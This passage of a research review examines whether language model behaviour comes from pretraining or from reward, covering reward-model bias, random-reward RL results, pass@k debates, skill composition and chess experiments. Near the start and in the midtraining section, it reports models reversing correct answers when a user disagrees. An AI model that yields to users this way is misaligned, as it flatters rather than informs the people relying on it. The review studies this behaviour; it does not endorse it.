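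An advocate of pretraining pull could cite the overall tendency to yield, which usually existed before fine-tuning. The pattern across questions is better evidence for the influence of fine-tuning, but not necessarily of reward, since part of the pattern formed during SFT. This pattern also seems to conflict with Itzhak and colleagues' finding that models from the same base have similar patterns of bias. However, Huang and Cai measured a different behaviour, and most of the models they compared had also gone through preference training. A crossed experiment that applied both light and heavy fine-tuning to the same base models could show whether the strength of fine-tuning explains the difference between the results.

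### Reward models with a pretraining of their own

A crossed design requires researchers to change pretraining without changing the reward. This is difficult when the reward comes from a reward model, because developers usually build reward models from existing language models.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model had scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model had scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The new study found more broadly that Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such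 as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing.

To test the cause, the researchers trained new reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. With another data set, it took about 100,000 comparisons to offset most of the difference, and after that many, reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two. All the new reward models started from instruction-tuned models, so earlier fine-tuning may have contributed. However, the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

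Identical preference data therefore does not guarantee an identical reward. Suppose two teams each build an assistant and a reward model from their own base model, and one assistant praises freedom 30 percentage points more often than the other. If the gap falls to 10 points when both teams use the same reward model, the other 20 points depended on the difference between the reward models. An audit of the reward models would show that one team's favoured freedom, while a comparison of the base models would trace the same preference to pretraining. Christian and colleagues measured reward models' scores but did not train assistants with them, so how much this affects an assistant is unknown. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of pretraining should use the same scoring system for every base model, preferably an automatic check or human ratings.

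Preference data can also pass on the effects of other models' training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 2 collected answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them, which produced 378,341 preference pairs. A habit that Olmo 2 acquired from these pairs could reflect the pretraining or fine-tuning of any of those models.

### Pretraining text that contains earlier rewards

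Contamination can also run the other way, from one model's reward into a later model's pretraining data. Juzek and Ward note that text written by today's models will become training data for later ones, and Parikh notes that models already write a growing share of the web. Suppose raters' preferences made a chatbot overuse "delve" in 2023, people published what it wrote, and a new base model learned from those pages. The new model would use the word often before any fine-tuning. A checkpoint series would correctly trace the habit to the new model's pretraining, but the original cause would be the reward given to the earlier model. The habit of mentioning goblins spread between OpenAI's models in a similar way, through SFT data.

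A high prior for a habit in a recent base model is therefore weak evidence that the habit came from human writing. Researchers could train the same network on text from before and after chatbots became common, then give both versions the same fine-tuning. This test would be imperfect because the topics people write about also change over time. Juzek and Ward raise the problem, as does Parikh, but they don't measure how large it is.

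### Midtraining and the boundary between stages

The instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining also blurs the distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning. In Huang and Cai's tests of Olmo 3 7B, a user's disagreement raised the rate of reversals by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points after 2,000 steps of midtraining. Researchers who began their comparison with the finished base model would attribute this jump to pretraining, even though the new data resembled the examples developers use for SFT.

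Instruction data does not always have this effect. The pretraining data of another open model, Apertus 8B, also included instruction-style text, but disagreement raised its reversal rate by only 10 points before SFT and by 27 points afterwards. Training data, objectives and duration changed together in these models, so Huang and Cai claim only to have located the changes, not to have identified their causes.

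Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by measuring a behaviour before and after midtraining. If it increases, they could find the cause by repeating midtraining without the instruction data and keeping everything else the same. If the behaviour then did not increase, the instruction data would be responsible for the original increase, whichever stage they assign it to.

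## Whether the commonest or the best-rewarded pattern wins

Suppose a base model solves arithmetic problems in two ways, and the less common one is more accurate. RL that rewards only correct answers could strengthen either one. The more accurate method earns more reward per attempt, but the more common method supplies more of the samples, and ordinary gradient training further favours common behaviours. To find out which method wins, researchers need to know what data the model was trained on and be able to recognise each method in its output.

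### Answer formats that researchers can trace

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, met both conditions by pretraining small models (150 million and 1 billion parameters) from scratch on different mixtures of mathematical text, then giving them the same RL. Models of the same size differed only in their pretraining data, so comparing them avoids the main weakness of studies that rely on released base models.

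Most mixtures combined general mathematical documents with one or more of three collections of worked answers. TinyGSM contains 12.3 million answers, each written as a short Python function that always has the same name ("function" format). OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million answers with Python code between a pair of tags ("tagged" format), and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million answers in ordinary prose ("prose" format). A simple text search can therefore identify which collection an answer resembles.

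The researchers ran RL on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. An answer received a reward of 1 if its final number was right and 0 otherwise, regardless of format. A 150M model pretrained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the function format during its first pass over the training questions, which was also when its accuracy rose fastest. By the end of training, its pass@64 had fallen slightly.

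The most informative comparison is between two other 150M models. Both were pretrained on one copy of the function answers, but one was pretrained on four copies of the tagged answers and the other on eight. Before RL, the model with four copies used the tagged format in 62 percent of its answers and the function format in 28 percent. Within the first pass of RL, the function format became dominant.

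The eightfold model started with a similar split, and its function answers were again more accurate than its tagged ones, but this time RL drove it to the tagged format. Its accuracy fell near the end of training and finished below the fourfold model's, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure of RL. When they replaced PPO with GRPO, another common RL algorithm, each model ended up favoring the same format as before, so the difference between the models is unlikely to be an accident of a single run.

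Model size also affected the outcome. A 1B model pretrained on all three collections moved to prose, although prose was its rarest format and its function answers were more accurate at the start. It ended up more accurate than the 150M model trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at reaching correct answers in prose, while the smaller one relied on simple, predictable code.

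| Model | Worked answers in pretraining | Commonest format before RL | Most accurate format before RL | Format after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | Function, tagged ×4 | Tagged | Function | Function |
| 150M | Function, tagged ×8 | Tagged | Function | Tagged |
| 1B | Function, tagged, prose | Function or tagged | Function | Prose |

The KL penalty had a smaller effect. When the researchers made it ten times stronger for the 150M model with all three formats, the function format still dominated, but some prose answers remained. Pass@1 was about the same, and pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave much the same result as the weak default. Under GRPO, even the stronger penalty did not preserve the other formats, perhaps because that algorithm applies the penalty differently.

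### Why neither rule fits every run

The most common format did not win in the fourfold model, the initially most accurate format did not win in the eightfold model, and neither did in the 1B model. Initial accuracy still predicted the winner better than frequency did for the 150M models, since the most accurate format won in most of their runs.

Someone who thinks reward determines which pattern wins could reply that the 1B model's prose answers improved faster than its code during RL and so came to earn more reward. On this account, reward still decides the outcome, but the rewards at the start of RL would not have predicted it.

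The eightfold result is harder to explain this way, because the model ended up worse than its fourfold counterpart. The gradient's bias towards common behaviours does not seem to be enough to explain it either. Suppose tagged answers make up 62 percent of the total and are right 20 percent of the time, function answers make up 28 percent, and the rest are always wrong. Under the ordinary gradient, the function format gains on the tagged format from the start if it is right at least 22 percent of the time. The more common format's advantage therefore outweighs only a small difference in accuracy. That advantage should also have affected both models about equally, since they started with similar shares of each format.

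Something else must have differed between the two models. Four more passes over the tagged answers may have made that format easier for RL to strengthen without making it much more frequent. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, but it would fit Gan and Isola's finding that a small change to a model's weights can produce a behaviour that did not show up in its samples. If so, the prior, defined as a probability, would capture only part of what pretraining contributes.

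The dominance of any single format is also puzzling, because the best policy under a KL penalty keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the base model. If function answers were right 30 percent of the time and tagged answers 20 percent, keeping only the correct ones would raise the function format's share of these answers from 31 to about 40 percent. In the fourfold run, the share rose to nearly 100 percent.

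This is probably because a small model can change its format much more easily than it can make every answer correct, so moving all its answers to the more accurate format is an easy way to earn more reward. Dymetman's three-token example showed the same kind of narrowing in a model that could not represent the ideal policy.

Results from expert iteration support this reading. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each question, kept the correct ones and used them for supervised fine-tuning of the original base model. This keeps the correct answers closer to their original proportions than PPO does, and after three rounds the models had moved only slightly towards one format. They also learned less. A model pretrained on eight copies of the function answers reached 60 percent on GSM8K with PPO but stayed below 45 percent with expert iteration.

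RL even reduced variety in choices that could not affect the reward. A model pretrained only on function answers initially used two kinds of quotation mark around its restatement of the question, both valid in Python, but settled on one during RL. The preference could have grown because one kind happened to accompany correct answers, or because the gradient reinforces whatever is already common. Either way, an observer could not have predicted it from the grading rule.

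The models learned more than which format to use. After RL on grade-school problems, the 1B model with all three formats rose from 33.4 to 43.8 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. GPT-4.5 classified most of the errors that RL had corrected as misreadings of the question or faults in reasoning. Models whose pretraining data included problems similar to the test problems improved most, so pretraining influenced these gains too.

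### Random rewards that raised test scores

The rewards in these experiments always carried information about which answers were right, but in 2025 Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the result and the dispute that followed. Alibaba's mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with accurate ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's scores also rose when the reward depended only on the answer's format, and even when it favoured wrong answers, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes.

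The rewards could not have identified good answers, and the outcome depended heavily on the base model. This seems at first to be strong evidence for pretraining pull, but researchers still disagree about which difference between the base models mattered.

When rewards are random, chance alone can change a model in a single run. GRPO compares each reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, so it makes the answers that happened to receive higher rewards more likely.

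In an idealised model, two formats start with shares of 62 and 38 percent, and random updates change the shares, with no average drift, until only one format is left. The more common format would then take over in 62 percent of runs. Chance alone would therefore favour the prior, but it would not raise accuracy on average, because the runs in which the better format won would be offset by those in which it lost. A reliable gain requires a consistent drift, and the three main explanations propose different sources for it.

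### Clipping, contamination and model strength

Shao and colleagues attributed the push to clipping, a safeguard in PPO and GRPO that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. With a limit of 20 percent, a token at 50 percent can rise to 60 percent before the limit applies, but a token at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent. Clipping could therefore favour habits that are already common. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning by writing code, which tends to produce correct answers.

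Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* by training the same Qwen model on random rewards with and without clipping, which never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. That improvement is much stronger evidence against the explanation than their calculation that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The calculation is weak evidence by itself because the unclipped part changes sign at random and mostly cancels out, whereas a small bias in one direction would accumulate.

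Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release. Only correct rewards produced stable gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that random or misleading rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

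Contamination explains the MATH-500 result well, but it may not explain every such gain. Chen and colleagues found a similar improvement in a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have seen the test, improved less. However, the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500. The effect is therefore not limited to Qwen, but memorised answers could still explain it.

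Chen and colleagues propose that the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model is on the training problems. A strong model produces few wrong answers, so few wrong answers get rewarded by chance. They calculate how much of the advantage due to correct answers is lost when rewards are random. In a group of 16 answers, the average loss is 4 units if eight answers are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. The loss also varies less for the stronger model, which fits the smoother training curves they observed.

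The same formula gives a loss of 1.75 when only two answers are correct. The average loss always equals the full advantage that accurate rewards would have given to correct answers. The calculation therefore helps explain why a strong model might be harmed less, but it is weaker as an explanation of why the model improves. Chen and colleagues also prove that accidental rewards for wrong answers make up a smaller part of the loss in strong models, but this result also concerns the amount of harm, not improvement.

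The experiments support the idea more than the formula does. When the researchers replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME contests, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without clearly improving. The distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved early in training on the same problems.

Some researchers doubt that there is a reliable effect to explain. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues, who attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and scoring and found that random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. On present evidence, contamination probably accounts for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, and clipping seems the least likely of the three proposed causes to be necessary.

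### Two learners with the same answers and rewards

A model's strength normally affects both the answers it samples and how it changes when trained on them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects using two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of the main pretraining stage and a later one that had also been trained on the first 5 billion tokens of midtraining.

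Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic word problems generated from templates. The researchers assigned every answer a reward by coin flip and trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, so in each comparison the two checkpoints saw the same answers with the same rewards. They repeated this 16 times with new answers and coin flips, and measured the results on a separate set of 200 problems.

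| Source of the answers | Learner | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The quality of the sampled answers can't explain the difference between two learners that trained on the same answers. That difference must come from the learners, which differed only in how much pretraining they had received. The answers seem to matter too, because each learner gained more on average from the later checkpoint's answers.

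The results varied widely between runs. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, most of the 4.5-point mean gain came from a single run that ended at 80 percent, and without that run the mean gain is only 0.4 points. The 13.7-point gain depends less on its best run, and is still 11.7 points without it.

Mao and colleagues planned six statistical tests, and only one remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing. It showed that the later checkpoint changed more than the earlier one, in either direction, when both were trained on the earlier one's answers. The evidence that the later checkpoint is easier to change is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reliably improves.

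Scoring is a further problem because some models answered a question and then invented another, and the main scoring program could pick up a number from the invented question. When the researchers ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier checkpoint scored 41.5 percent and the later one 14.5 percent before RL, the reverse of the original order. With either set of answers, the later checkpoint then rose to about 39 percent, while the earlier one fell. The two still responded differently to the same training, but the later checkpoint only reached about the earlier one's starting score. Part of its gain may have come from a change in how it presented answers.

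### Three stages in the response to reward

Mao and colleagues also followed OLMo 2 through pretraining. They took 37 checkpoints and gave each one separate RL runs with accurate and random rewards, usually four and eight runs respectively, on the same kind of arithmetic. They describe three stages:

- Early in pretraining, the model is "dormant". After 34 billion tokens, accurate rewards raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points and random rewards by 0.5.
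- Later it becomes "receptive". At the end of the main stage, after 3,896 billion tokens, accurate rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards 4.3.
- In midtraining it becomes "autodidactic", or self-taught. After 5 billion tokens of midtraining, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

The receptive stage shows that a model's accuracy before RL can be a poor guide to how it will respond to RL. The checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5 percent before RL. With accurate rewards, the earlier one reached an average of about 5 percent and the later one about 31 percent. Pretraining had made the later checkpoint far more responsive to reward without changing its score. The fourfold and eightfold models in *Echo Chamber* may have had a similar hidden difference, since they also looked alike before RL but responded differently to it.

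The training data may explain the jump in midtraining. OLMo 2's midtraining mixture included grade-school mathematics problems and a version of TinyGSM, so the model had recently trained on the kind of task used in the test. But the data mixture and learning rate changed at the same time, and the study did not separate their effects. Timing also varied with the task and the model. Accurate rewards taught OLMo 2 to look up invented facts long before they taught it arithmetic. In OLMo 3, large gains from random rewards appeared only later in midtraining. SmolLM2, a smaller open model, did not get past the receptive stage at any checkpoint tested.

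The response to random rewards is unstable, and the term "autodidactic" overstates it. Across the 12 midtraining checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. The study's most striking figures are the best results among several random seeds. For example, at the checkpoint after 21 billion tokens of midtraining, accuracy began at 26 percent and the best of eight runs ended at 89.5 percent, but five of the eight ended below where they started.

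Of the 96 random-reward runs during midtraining, the best 15 ended with an accuracy of at least 50 percent. When the researchers counted only correct answers on a separate line in the requested form, all 15 fell below 50 percent and 11 scored zero. These models had become better at producing the right number somewhere in the response, but many had stopped putting it where the instructions asked.

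The effect of random rewards also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. After training on these prompts with random rewards, 16 of 32 runs changed by more than 10 points, four of which improved. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, none of 32 runs changed that much. The instruction seems to have led the model to sample mathematical habits, which the random rewards could then strengthen or weaken.

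### What a gain under random rewards can show

Mao and colleagues prove that when rewards are random, replacing the answer key with a different one does not change the probability of any possible course of training. Any improvement must therefore come from some combination of the starting model, the prompts, the training algorithm and luck.

Such a gain is evidence that the base model needed little change to perform better, but it does not show that the better behaviour was already likely before RL. RL may have strengthened a common habit such as writing code, brought out a memorised answer, or changed where the model put its final number. To tell these apart, researchers need new test problems and a record of what the model did before RL, including how often it used each method.

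They also need to report all their runs. If they pick the best of eight by its test score, their result depends on the answer key again. The choice conveys at most three bits of information, but it can be the difference between a model that scores 3 percent and one that scores 89.5 percent. The average over all the runs, including those that collapsed, is a better estimate of what random rewards do.

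We can learn much less from random rewards about what accurate rewards do. Qwen gained 21.4 points with random rewards, 74 percent of the 29.1 it gained with accurate ones, but this does not show that pretraining caused 74 percent of the gain from accurate rewards. Accurate rewards might reach the same score by a different route, such as teaching a method that also works on new problems. Two quite different kinds of training can also end up with similar scores if the test has a ceiling.

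The gain from random rewards, as a share of the gain from accurate ones, varies greatly with the model and the task. At the end of OLMo 2's main pretraining stage, it was about 5 percent, although the runs also differed in one minor training setting. This gap is evidence for reward selection, but the same accurate rewards had produced almost no gain after 34 billion tokens of pretraining, so the later 79.5-point gain required both the reward and the pretraining before it.

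## Whether more reinforcement learning takes models beyond their pretraining

A third view is that the explanation for a fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on how much RL the model has had. On this view, light RL mostly selects among behaviours that pretraining made available, while heavy RL builds strategies that no text in the pretraining data showed. An assistant's habits would then come mostly from the characters it learned from text if it had little RL, and more from its rewards if it had a lot.

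One argument for this view is that each rewarded step makes the next one easier to sample, so a long training run may reach behaviours that the base model would practically never produce. Another is that a check for correct answers rewards any method that works, whether or not a person would use it. Imitating a good mathematician earns a lot of reward at first, but once the model does this reliably, it can earn more only by doing something the mathematician would not do. Marks and colleagues accept that longer runs could weaken their persona account.

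If the view is right, RL should give a model abilities its base model lacks, but only later in training. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing which problems a model can solve before and after RL.

### The pass@k dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models with and without RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems, drawing up to 1,024 answers to each problem. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the models without RL caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

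A made-up case shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 percent of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rose from 2 to 45 percent, but its pass@256 fell from about 99 to 50 percent.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through an RL run on competition mathematics:

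| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over this range, more RL made the model more reliable but slightly narrowed what it could solve, the opposite of what the third view predicts for a long run. In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME contest at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

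Lucky guesses are a serious concern with so many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues removed problems the model could guess without reasoning, and the trend remained. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the grade-school set GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. Guessing is much less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

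RL probably failed to find solutions that the network could have learned from examples. When another team fine-tuned a similar Qwen model on reasoning written by a stronger model, the fine-tuned model's pass@k rose at every k that Yue and colleagues tested.

The length of the run may explain part of this failure. The 450 steps produced about 460,000 answers to 2,000 training problems, or roughly 230 answers per problem. A problem the base model cannot solve in 256 attempts would therefore rarely have produced any reward during the run. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would surpass the base model.

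*ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues, argues that more reinforcement learning can take models beyond their pretraining. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), prolonged RL enabled models to solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve under extensive sampling. If so, Yue and colleagues' table shows only the earlier effects of RL training.

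The results also depend on which problems are tested. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems for which a small Qwen model's most likely answer was wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 samples. But 23.5 percent of its individual attempts were already right, so these problems were very unlikely to reveal a new ability.

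### What a finite number of samples can show

A rare behaviour can fail to appear in k attempts, so pass@k cannot prove that it was absent from the base model. A method that the model uses once in 100,000 answers has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 1,024 samples. If RL then makes the method common, researchers will probably report it as a new ability.

At the other extreme, Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. If any nonzero probability counts as "already there", the claim that RL adds nothing to a language model is trivially true. They prefer to ask whether the base model succeeds within a realistic number of attempts. This is a sensible standard for practical access, but the result depends on how many attempts are realistic. A strategy that counts as new in 2025 could stop counting as new once sampling becomes a hundred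 times cheaper.

Pass@k also counts correct answers regardless of method, and a base model and an RL-trained model might solve the same problem in entirely different ways. To check, Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the RL-trained model's answers were to the base model, and found them about as predictable as the base model's own more typical answers. This is direct evidence against a new method, but it comes from only 16 answers to each of two problems.

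Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by inventing a task that pretraining text could not have covered and looking at how the model solves it.

### Putting known skills together

A model may be able to carry out two operations separately and still fail to apply one to the result of the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied whether RL can teach this step. They invented string-transforming functions with uninformative names such as "func_16" and taught a model to predict what each one does. They then hid the definitions and ran RL on problems that used the functions.

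RL that included pairs, with one function applied to the output of another, taught the model to combine functions and to handle longer chains that it had never trained on. Supervised training on the same data had neither effect, and RL on single functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. A blog post about the paper, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that as the number of samples grew, the model without RL caught up on single functions and, to a lesser extent, on pairs, but the RL-trained model kept a large lead on chains of three or more. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the earlier pass@k results hold only for tasks on which the base model already does well.

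The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, as long as the model already knew the basic operations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown directly. After RL, the models could handle more numbers than in training and write expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones.

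Other experiments found much less improvement beyond pretraining. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on each skill but usually failed when a problem required two together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reported more success when models wrote programs that simulate moving objects. After RL on separate skills such as rotation and gravity, success on several unseen combinations rose from near zero to 60–70 percent. The paper attributes the difference to the task, since a programmer can often combine two simulations by merging their code, whereas combining two mathematical skills may require a new idea. In both studies, success stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively different approach.

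Researchers also disagree about whether a model must have seen some composition before RL starts. *Select and Improve* (2026) ran RL on chains of three to five algebra problems. The model improved if its SFT data had included chains of two. Without them, it did not improve at all, although it could solve the individual parts. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, similarly report that SFT teaches models to combine operations and that RL maintains this ability without extending it to deeper combinations.

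The length of the training chains could explain part of the conflict with Yuan and colleagues. Suppose an untrained model passes a result correctly from one part to the next 10 percent of the time. If it gets the parts themselves right, it will complete about one in ten chains of two but only one in 10,000 chains of five. RL therefore has plenty of successes to reinforce on pairs but almost none on long chains. If so, SFT and RL on short chains both help by making the model succeed on longer chains often enough for RL to reinforce. Nobody has yet tested this by running both kinds of training on both tasks.

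*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. The lesson for developers is fairly clear despite the dispute, which is that a model can have a lot of RL and still not learn to combine its skills if the rewards never require it.

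### Chess from human games to puzzles

Researchers can study this question more closely in chess, because they can choose all the pretraining data and measure the probability of every legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on only the moves of human games from the website Lichess. The full collection came to 54 billion tokens.

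For SFT, the researchers used a pretrained model to sample possible continuations of a puzzle position, arranged them as a tree, and wrote out the tree branch by branch, followed by the solution. The models learned to reason in chess moves, without ordinary language. In RL, a model received a reward of 1 if it played every move of the solution and 0 if it made any mistake. The test set had 1,480 puzzles at five levels of difficulty and shared no positions with the training data.

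Shen and colleagues tracked how a model with 50 million parameters changed over 750 steps of RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised the probability of a correct move that had started outside the top three, at below 5 percent. The model also became more confident in a wrong move more often as difficulty increased.

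Two of these changes occurred together on one hard puzzle. The pretrained model gave about 95 percent of its probability to one wrong move and almost none to the correct one. SFT spread the probability over many moves but left the correct one low. During RL, the correct move rose to first place, while a different wrong move kept a substantial share. Since the test positions never appeared in training, all these changes came from updates on other puzzles.

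Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as "nearly absent" before RL, but the 5 percent threshold is high for that description. A move with a probability of 4 percent has a 98 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, so an RL run could easily sample it. The threshold also applies to the model after SFT, so the result is weak evidence of how likely these moves were in the base model.

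The result rules out one simple account of RL, that it only sharpens the existing distribution. Sharpening raises every probability to the same power and rescales, so two moves at 60 and 20 percent, a ratio of 3 to 1, might end up at 9 to 1. It can't make a less likely move overtake a more likely one, which RL did here. The closest fit to uniform sharpening explained only 56 percent of the variation in the final model's log-probabilities. Reward selection can explain such reversals, because a large enough reward can overcome a low prior.

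Pass@1 rose in every run, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell, so better moves did not widen coverage much. This agrees with Yue and colleagues, and the analysis of individual moves suggests why. RL found correct moves on some hard puzzles and reinforced wrong ones on others, so gains and losses partly cancelled out. The models also learned to consider more alternatives without looking further ahead, and they rarely found a full line that required four correct moves of their own.

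### Pretraining loss as a predictor

The chess study also measured how pretraining affects the return on RL. Shen and colleagues combined four model sizes with different amounts of pretraining and ran RL from 36 starting points. Over the range they studied, performance followed this approximate rule:

pass@1 after RL = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C₀)

L is the pretraining loss, which is lower when the model predicts human games better. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the compute spent on RL and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at C₀, and g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in C.

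Models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after RL. The rank correlation had a strength of 0.93 at the smallest reference amount of RL and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 would mean that pretraining loss perfectly predicted the order of the models' scores. Models pretrained on more tokens also tended to improve faster during RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same two patterns across 14 checkpoints.

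Here pretraining became a better predictor as RL grew, whereas an advocate of the third view might have expected it to matter less. However, the scores at each reference amount of RL come from fitted curves and not always from runs of that length. For the models with 20 million parameters, the researchers could also estimate where performance would level off with unlimited RL. The estimates ran from 12 to 47 percent and were higher for better-pretrained models.

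However, this evidence shows how well the models play, not whether they play like the people whose games they learned from. Good pretraining might give RL a better starting point for discovering unfamiliar strategies, in which case low loss would predict both high scores and departures from human play. Other networks have reached superhuman strength at chess without human games, so those games are not a general ceiling on what RL can learn. The ceilings here probably reflect the small networks, the puzzles and the training method as well as the pretraining.

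### Shortcuts that pretraining never contained

Abdulsalam and colleagues offer the best evidence so far that RL can teach a model a method missing from its pretraining data. They invented a language of 20 symbols and rules that expand a symbol into a short string or contract the string back into the symbol. For example, one rule might contract "ae" to "c" and another "bc" to "a". They pretrained a small model from scratch on random chains of steps, each applying a single rule.

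The RL task was to reduce a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the final symbol and the format, so the model could earn it even if some intermediate steps were invalid. The easiest problems fitted within the limit. Each higher level needed one more single-rule step than the level below, so the model could solve the harder problems only by finding a shorter way to reach the target.

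The base model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 at the two hardest. After RL, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps into what the researchers call macros. For example, it could go straight from "bae" to "a" without first turning "bae" into "bc". It also learned to apply separate rules in different parts of a string at once.

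These shortcuts, or macros, became more common only after RL had made the model better at single steps. Their use began to rise around iteration 5,000, and they outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, when the model used a macro, it was usually one it had found earlier, so it had built up a stock of methods and was no longer relying on new lucky guesses.

Training only on the model's own successful answers produced more invalid shortcuts and fewer valid ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to failed attempts, which RL also learns from. Suppose four of eight answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. Training on the successes alone teaches the model the shortcut. RL compares the two groups and discourages the shortcut because it is more common among the failures.

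Pretraining still made a large difference. When the pretraining chains rarely contained several contractions in a row, the same RL never reliably produced macros. Adding more contractions without putting them in a row did not help much. The model needed practice with sustained reductions before RL could shorten them.

The base model failed on the hardest problems largely because its normal method did not fit within the 256-token limit. With a larger limit, it might have solved some of them one step at a time. RL went beyond the base model by adding a shorter procedure, but not necessarily by enabling it to solve problems that the base model could not solve by any method.

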